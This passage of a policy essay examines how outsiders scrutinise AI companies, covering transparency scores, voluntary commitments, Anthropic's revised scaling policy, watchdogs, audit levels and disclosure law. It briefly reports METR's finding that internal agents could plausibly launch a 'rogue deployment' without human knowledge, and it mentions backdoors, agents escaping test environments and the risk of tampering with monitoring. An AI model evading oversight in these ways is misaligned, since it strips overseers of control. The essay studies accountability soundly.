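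Companies have also become less willing to cooperate. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

Direct questions still prompted more disclosure from the companies that answered. After researchers sent companies provisional scores in 2025, companies corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average final score was almost 10 points higher. But the large developers clustered in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect they want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a very good one. IBM, by contrast, sells to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. Customers may therefore keep up the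 pressure for longer than researchers can.

### The White House commitments

The 2023 commitments to the White House came with no system for checking whether companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Apple had joined the original 15 in July 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

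Companies scored worst on securing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The study also has no earlier scores, so it cannot show whether signing changed how the companies behaved.

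A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed how they protect their model weights. The two groups of companies overlap only partly, but Wan and colleagues report that some companies disclosed this information because they were asked to for the Index, so the secrecy was at least partly habit.

### Google's late model card

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It had promised to report on its models' risks, first to the White House and then at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Reporters soon noticed that the model card was missing. Google published a short one in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that it contained little detail.

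On August 29, an open letter signed by 60 members of the UK Parliament and organised by the campaign group PauseAI accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The model card had by then been public for four months, so the letter cannot have prompted Google to publish it, though the press coverage in the spring may have.

Google maintained that it had kept its commitments. The dispute was partly about whether an experimental model counts as released. A company can control when its duty to report begins if it can choose when to stop calling a model experimental. The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.

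Google published the model card for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the day of release in November 2025. This may be a lasting improvement, but an embarrassing letter was not Google's only reason to change its routine. It also had a legal reason, because California had passed SB 53, which includes a reporting duty, two months earlier.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping someone make biological weapons, and specified the safeguards Anthropic would need once a model reached a threshold. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

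Anthropic had issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026, and some early revisions loosened rules that had proved inconvenient (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it decided that its next level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and it put that level into effect the same month. To its credit, Anthropic records these changes in a public log, without which outsiders would probably never have learned of the three-day delay.

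Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but passing could not prove they were dangerous. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable states. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, less careful developers would take the lead.

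Anthropic replaced the promise with a report on overall risk every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. It kept its existing safeguards.

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* accuses Anthropic of having "quietly gutted" its central safeguard. "Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published a long explanation. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

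Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give the most balanced assessment. They note that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise was therefore never unconditional, but many people believed it was, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund prefer an honest revision to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They also warn that the old promise made it embarrassing to release a dangerous model, whereas a report that admits a high risk and defends the release anyway will provoke a much weaker public reaction.

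Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew its promise rather than breaking it, so the revision is not misconduct as defined here. This is a weakness of scrutiny based on promises, because critics can hold a company to a promise only while it remains in force, and the company can change it before it becomes burdensome to keep. SB 53 does not prevent this, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document and the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

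Critics did win some smaller changes. After readers complained about unclear wording, version 3.1 stated plainly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. One of the new goals Anthropic set itself was to build an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic judged that it had met this goal in October, three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

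On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause fulfills part of a commitment the company had dropped nine months earlier, which covered training as well as release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. Its title recalls the employees' petition, Pacing the Frontier, so pressure from staff may have contributed to the pause, along with the agent incidents of the summer. But if Anthropic ends the pause early, outsiders can't accuse it of breaking a promise.

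Another concession is too recent to judge. In October safety advocates attacked a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had written, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected that the draft would have overridden a good deal of state law. A company gives up little by rewriting a draft, so the revision is weaker evidence of Anthropic's willingness to give way than a delayed product would be.

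Other companies' frameworks are harder to follow over time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation, and where a company keeps no log of changes, readers cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Many of the commitments were also too vague to break, such as a statement that a company "may consider" a pause.

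### Who keeps watch

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and a few others joined later. The Midas Project built a public tracker that graded each company on whether it had published one. The group also looks for unannounced changes to companies' policies.

xAI shows what such a tracker can do. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and said that a revised version would follow within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed, and the technology press reported it. xAI published the final version in August. Without a watcher who had written down the date, hardly anyone would have noticed the delay, but noticing it did not make xAI act quickly.

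| Watcher | What it follows | People and money | How active it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Seoul commitments and changes to company policies | A few staff, supported by donations | Filed a complaint about OpenAI in February 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices of the leading developers | Mainly one person, Zach Stein-Perlman | Launched in 2024; seems to have been largely dormant since 2025 |
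| AI Safety Index | Grades for companies' safety practices | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with a very large gift from one cryptocurrency donor | Three editions from December 2024 to December 2025 |
| SaferAI's ratings | Safety frameworks | A small nonprofit; six of its staff wrote the 2025 study | Graded 12 frameworks in 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure by developers | Eight researchers, mostly at universities | Third edition in December 2025, after a year's work |

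Most of these projects would struggle to survive the loss of one or two people. Academic teams also have other work, and a company may hire their members. Kevin Klyman, who helped lead the 2025 Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had already finalized the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. But people who might later work for a company they grade have a reason to score it leniently.

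### Who would pay for criticism?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that criticism of AI companies is what economists call a public good: many people benefit from it whether or not they pay for it, so too few of them pay. Suppose a yearly check of AI companies' promises costs $300,000 and is worth 10 cents to each of 10 million people. The check is worth $1 million in total, but nobody has a reason to pay more than 10 cents for it, and everybody can read it for free.

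The harms of speaking out, meanwhile, fall on the critic. Many people with the skills to judge an AI company would like to work for one someday and expect that a reputation for attacking the companies would count against them. Much of the money for AI safety comes from the companies or from donors with ties to them. Critics also risk seeming reckless or unserious to their peers. On this view, the public hears less criticism of the companies than experts privately believe is warranted.

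Klyman's move to Google suggests that grading companies carefully does not ruin a career. It may even help one, because it shows that the grader knows the industry well. But companies find detailed scorecards the easiest kind of criticism to accept. They may be less forgiving of someone who argues that they should stop building more powerful models.

More criticism is not always better. A false accusation wastes attention, and a critic who never acknowledges an improvement gives a company no reason to make one. Criticism can also punish openness. Anthropic's published log of its own shortfalls gave critics material that a company without such a log doesn't provide. Graders can correct for this by counting nondisclosure as a failure, as the Transparency Index does. xAI and Midjourney, which disclosed very little, shared its lowest score of 14.

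A donor might also get more for the same money by supporting legislation, since a law can force companies to answer. But passing a new law requires evidence that voluntary promises fail, and somebody has to collect it. The public-good argument is more convincing for dull, accurate record-keeping than for criticism in general, because scandals already attract plenty of commentators and few people want to spend a year filling in 1,300 scores.

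In Just Security, a member of Meta's Oversight Board proposes an industry-wide fund for independent oversight, so that no oversight body depends on a single company. The board, which rules on Meta's decisions about users' posts, gets all its money from Meta. A shared fund could pay for oversight in the quiet years between scandals, as long as companies could not stop contributing when they disliked the results.

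## What can public scrutiny not see or stop?

More money would let outsiders watch AI companies for longer, but it would not show them test results a company never published or undo harm they discovered too late.

### Conduct that leaves no public trace

In November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said they feared unreleased models were too unsafe to release. More than two dozen sources described a dangerously widening gap between AI's power and people's control over it (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Readers could not check these fears because they could not use the models.

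METR's access to AI companies let it assess a risk that nobody could have assessed by using a public chatbot. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies told it how their staff used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

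A company's security is just as hard for the public to see. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may protect its public service well while leaving its training computers or model weights exposed. Thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and there are probably other cases the public doesn't know about.

Even when a model is public, testers who can only send requests and read the answers miss a good deal, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). They cannot examine the model separately from the filters around it, or retrain it slightly to see whether a dormant ability returns. They are also unlikely to find a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only after a particular trigger.

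One way to expose internal models is to make companies release them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to let the public use the model for at least 90 days before using it this way. Users could then find faults before the company relied on the model for its most important research.

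The proposal would work badly for a model that is too dangerous to release. The company would have to either release it anyway or give up using it to build the next model, although giving it up might be safer. The public version might also have safeguards that the internal version lacks, in which case outsiders would be testing a different system from the one the company's researchers use.

### Evidence that should stay private

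Some safety evidence is too dangerous to publish. Developers withhold details of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, and Brundage and colleagues note that even test questions and answers may contain information that should not circulate. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because a developer can then train a model on the answers.

Other evidence is safe to publish but hard to interpret. Suppose a company reports that its model answered 60 percent of a set of virology questions correctly. That would be alarming if the questions covered practical problems that experienced scientists fail to solve, but not if the answers were in any textbook. A reporter would need a virologist who had seen the questions to tell which was true.

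A company can also claim secrecy as an excuse to withhold information. A good answer is to let a trusted outsider read the full document and judge whether the omissions are reasonable. METR has done this for at least one developer's safety document and published its judgment. The public learns little about what was withheld but can be more confident that there was a good reason to withhold it. This only works if the company agrees to give the outsider access.

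### How companies shape what others know

Outsiders often rely on information the company produced or selected. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to describe four ways companies can keep risks from becoming known. They call these information generation, information visibility, perceived information credibility and information acknowledgment.

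Companies can influence which research is done and how. In the 1960s the sugar industry paid Harvard scientists for a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease. An AI company has an easier option. It runs most of the tests on its own models, so it can skip any that might produce an unwelcome result.

Companies can limit who sees their research results, both inside and outside the company. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recounts how tobacco and asbestos companies hid research on the harms of their products for decades. OpenAI's old exit agreements also limited what former employees could tell the public, whether or not the company intended this.

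A company can also attack the credibility of evidence that becomes public. Tobacco companies learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer, then paid for campaigns to deny it, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Meta's response was much milder when it called the Wall Street Journal's chatbot tests contrived, and companies are entitled to dispute tests they think are unfair. But outsiders have to work out whether such an objection is sincere.

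Finally, a company can avoid acknowledging a risk. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that US companies often describe AI risks to investors in vague or hypothetical language. Many technology companies attribute the risks to misuse by others and rarely mention their own part. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

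None of this proves that AI companies have copied the tobacco industry. Vague language can come from a cautious lawyer as well as from a plan to deceive, and outsiders can't tell which from the language alone.

Company secrets sometimes get out, but it can take decades. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a medical professor in San Francisco, received thousands of pages that a paralegal had copied from the files of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis the next year, and lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions more pages. By then, more than 40 years had passed since scientists had first published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

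A leak also cannot reveal the result of a test that nobody ran. Ezell and Bucknall therefore propose compulsory experiments, as well as better protection for whistleblowers and tighter limits on what companies may keep confidential.

### Vivid stories and grave risks

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. The chatbot's message is easy to put in a headline because it has one victim and a shocking quotation. The search changes may have affected far more people, but a reporter would need several paragraphs to explain why they mattered.

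Some of the risks that experts consider gravest have no single victim or date. In a survey that Saeri and colleagues use for comparison, 272 experts judged which AI risks were likely to cause the most severe harm between 2025 and 2030. Their top five included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and competition that rewards speed over safety. The last two can build up for years without an event that newspapers would report.

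Public databases of AI incidents, which depend heavily on news coverage, give a rough idea of what gets noticed. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the SEC. Of these, 796 were system failures and only 40 concerned the concentration of power. This is weak evidence about attention, because a newspaper can discuss a slow process at length without describing an "incident". A better test would compare how much coverage each risk receives with the experts' ranking.

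Critics also disagree about what counts as a distraction. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that "decoys", including the debate about AI safety, draw scholars and journalists away from the money, infrastructure and relationships that give AI companies their power. Somebody who fears losing control of AI systems might argue that business deals distract from that danger. The paper's argument is also hard to test, because it holds that decoys help the industry even when well-meaning critics create them.

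A vivid story can still lead to less obvious ones. The attack on Hugging Face prompted volunteers to look for similar failures, which led them to the German wiki. It did not prompt them to look for badly protected model weights, which they could not have done from outside anyway.

### Does criticism teach companies to stay silent?

Brundage and colleagues warn that media backlash after safety incidents could lead developers to obscure important information and outside assessors to soften their conclusions.

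The evidence for this warning is mixed. Developers' falling transparency scores are consistent with it, but copyright lawsuits and commercial rivalry could also explain them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk, so disclosure may protect a listed company when something goes wrong.

Their own results show that companies have become more willing to name risks in general. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company had not disclosed to investors, either before the incident or in its next report, fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Public criticism of AI grew over this period, so it evidently did not stop companies from publishing warnings.

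Companies remained much less willing to discuss particular failures than to give general warnings. They reported fewer than 2 percent of the 1,901 incidents, and revised their risk disclosures to mention only about 1 percent. A general warning helps a company defend itself against investors' lawsuits, but admitting a particular failure may help the people suing it. Lawyers would probably advise companies to behave this way even without hostile journalists, so the study does not show that criticism caused the silence.

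### When the harm comes first

In 1937 a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States, and the law began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling a new drug only after those deaths. Brundage and colleagues give several examples of industries that accepted rigorous outside checks only after a disaster. Public scrutiny has often worked the same way, with journalists investigating a product after it has hurt someone.

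Public scrutiny that comes after harm has begun can still prevent further harm if the product can be withdrawn. Theranos's customers could have their blood tested again elsewhere. But nobody can recall stolen model weights, and later reporting cannot help people an engineered disease has already killed.

Deterrence could prevent such harm only if L could be made large enough that p × L > G. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

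Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion can gain $5 billion by skipping a safety test, but skipping it creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cause $15 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $15 billion, three times the gain, so the company should run the test. But even if investigators always identify the culprit and courts take everything it owns, the company's own expected loss is only $1.5 billion, so it still gains on average by skipping the test. Deterring it would require a loss of $5 trillion, more than three times what the company is worth.

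In general, if q is the chance of a disaster, D the damage and V the value of the company, punishment after the event fails whenever

q × V < G < q × D

A smaller company is even harder to deter. If it is worth $50 billion, its expected loss in this example is $50 million.

Managers have other reasons to be careful. They could go to prison, and a global disaster might kill them and their families. But these reasons are weak if they believe the chance of disaster is one in a million rather than one in a thousand.

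The cap matters much less if someone discovers the skipped test before the disaster. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, a loss of just over $25 billion, less than 2 percent of the company's value, would be enough to deter it. Scrutiny of risky conduct can therefore deter a company when scrutiny of disasters cannot, if the conduct is visible and the penalty is large enough.

Current fines may be too small to deter a company. Allmendinger and colleagues list some of the highest maximum fines, including 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for AI practices that the EU prohibits and 10 percent under Britain's rules for online services. If the company in the example had annual revenue of $60 billion, a 7 percent fine would be $4.2 billion, and the company would still gain from skipping the test even if it were certain to be fined. The rest of the necessary loss would have to come from customers,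 investors or an order to stop using the model.

Near misses give outsiders another chance to act in time, though a disaster can happen without a smaller, visible incident before it. Brundage and colleagues note that in aviation and other dangerous industries, near misses are often early warnings of worse failures. The attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, could be such a warning.

### What auditors with inside access could add

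Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each with more access than the one below. They estimated the costs in January 2026 and described the estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually weeks; tests of one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Undisclosed models; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
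| 2: moderate | Months; samples of logs, internal safety documents, interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
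| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels were not yet feasible when they wrote.

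Such audits would remove some of the obstacles outsiders face. Auditors could examine internal models and security, read confidential evidence under secure conditions and repeat a company's own tests. They could also work through a standard list of risks instead of waiting for a striking story, and report problems before a release. Still, the lowest level of audit would not reveal models a company hasn't disclosed. The proposed list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

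An audit does not remove the cap on losses either. It can reveal a danger in time to act on it, but someone other than the auditor must have the power to stop the company.

Another weakness is that auditors have a reason to please the companies that choose and pay them, as is often the case in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues mention that rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI companies would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15 percent, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10 percent. There may not be enough such companies. Alternatives include payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry-wide levy, but there is little evidence about which works best.

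An assessor that refuses payment, as METR did at OpenAI, still isn't independent, because the company controls its access. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR first gave each company a private report when preparing its report on internal models, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used.

A company could also narrow an assessment after agreeing to it, as OpenAI was accused of doing in December 2026. OpenAI had invited Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, to place six evaluators inside the company for four months. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The public cannot judge who is right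 without seeing the full agreement. But Meinke complained on social media, where journalists and other critics could take up the issue, so informal scrutiny may help protect the terms of an audit.

A legal requirement would make independent evaluations less dependent on companies' consent. The EU's code of practice already asks companies that sign it to obtain such evaluations, if they can find qualified assessors. Finding them may be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025.

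### Would compulsory disclosure make up the difference?

One remedy for outsiders' lack of information is to make companies publish it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that compulsory reporting of safety test results could deter developers from sacrificing safety for speed. Disclosure has changed conduct in other industries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers once they had to report those emissions.

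AI companies may be harder to change through public scrutiny. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies in rules that require developers to disclose their training data.

The first, which they call the specification gap, arises when the law requires information that does not serve its purpose. California's training-data law, which xAI is challenging, requires a developer to disclose whether its data include copyrighted works. A novelist who wants to know whether the developer used a particular book cannot tell from a general "yes". A safety rule could fail in the same way if it required a company to list its tests but not the conditions under which it ran them.

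The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone checks. Food labels, a popular model for AI disclosure, have this problem. In 1994 US officials found that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the two responsible agencies later stopped checking random samples. California's training-data law names no specific agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that discloses honestly could face a much more expensive copyright lawsuit, so it may prefer to break the disclosure law.

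The third fallacy, the impact gap, is to assume that accurate information will change what companies do. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for listing too much than too little. AI companies can similarly protect themselves by warning investors about every imaginable risk. Customers may also have no alternative if all developers use similar data.

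Securities law also has a specification gap, since it requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Both figures overstate how much companies disclosed, because the study counted even a general sentence about the risk as disclosure.

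Mines and emissions were easier cases because injuries and tonnes of carbon dioxide can be counted, so readers could compare companies and see whether they improved. AI regulators could start with similar measures, such as how often an agent escaped its test environment or how many days a safety test lasted, but they would also need to check the figures. In *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, Meehan (2023) argues for a funded agency, independent audits and penalties that apply to company leaders.

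Compulsory disclosure would therefore help informal scrutiny but could not replace inspection. Disclosure also depends on informal scrutiny, because hardly any customers will read a long technical report. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules with journalists, academics and nonprofits in mind, since they can explain the reports to everyone else.

### Which tasks suit outsiders?

Outsiders are best at proving that a fault exists, because one good example is enough. They can compare a company's promises with its published documents, reproduce a chatbot's dangerous answer, or find an agent's posts on somebody else's website. They can also ask who paid for an audit and what the auditors were not allowed to see. Volunteers can do much of this cheaply, and the company cannot easily stop them.

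Volunteers cannot prove that a model is safe by testing a few thousand requests. Suppose they send it 3,000 typical requests and find no dangerous answers. If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. At a billion requests a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a million dangerous answers a day. Criminals also choose unusual requests on purpose, so a test of typical requests is even weaker evidence about deliberate misuse.

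Outsiders are also poorly placed to confirm that a company has no hidden models or that its weights are secure, because this requires continuing access and, if the company refuses, the legal power to compel it. Where a mistake could cause irreversible harm, someone with that power has to check before the company acts.
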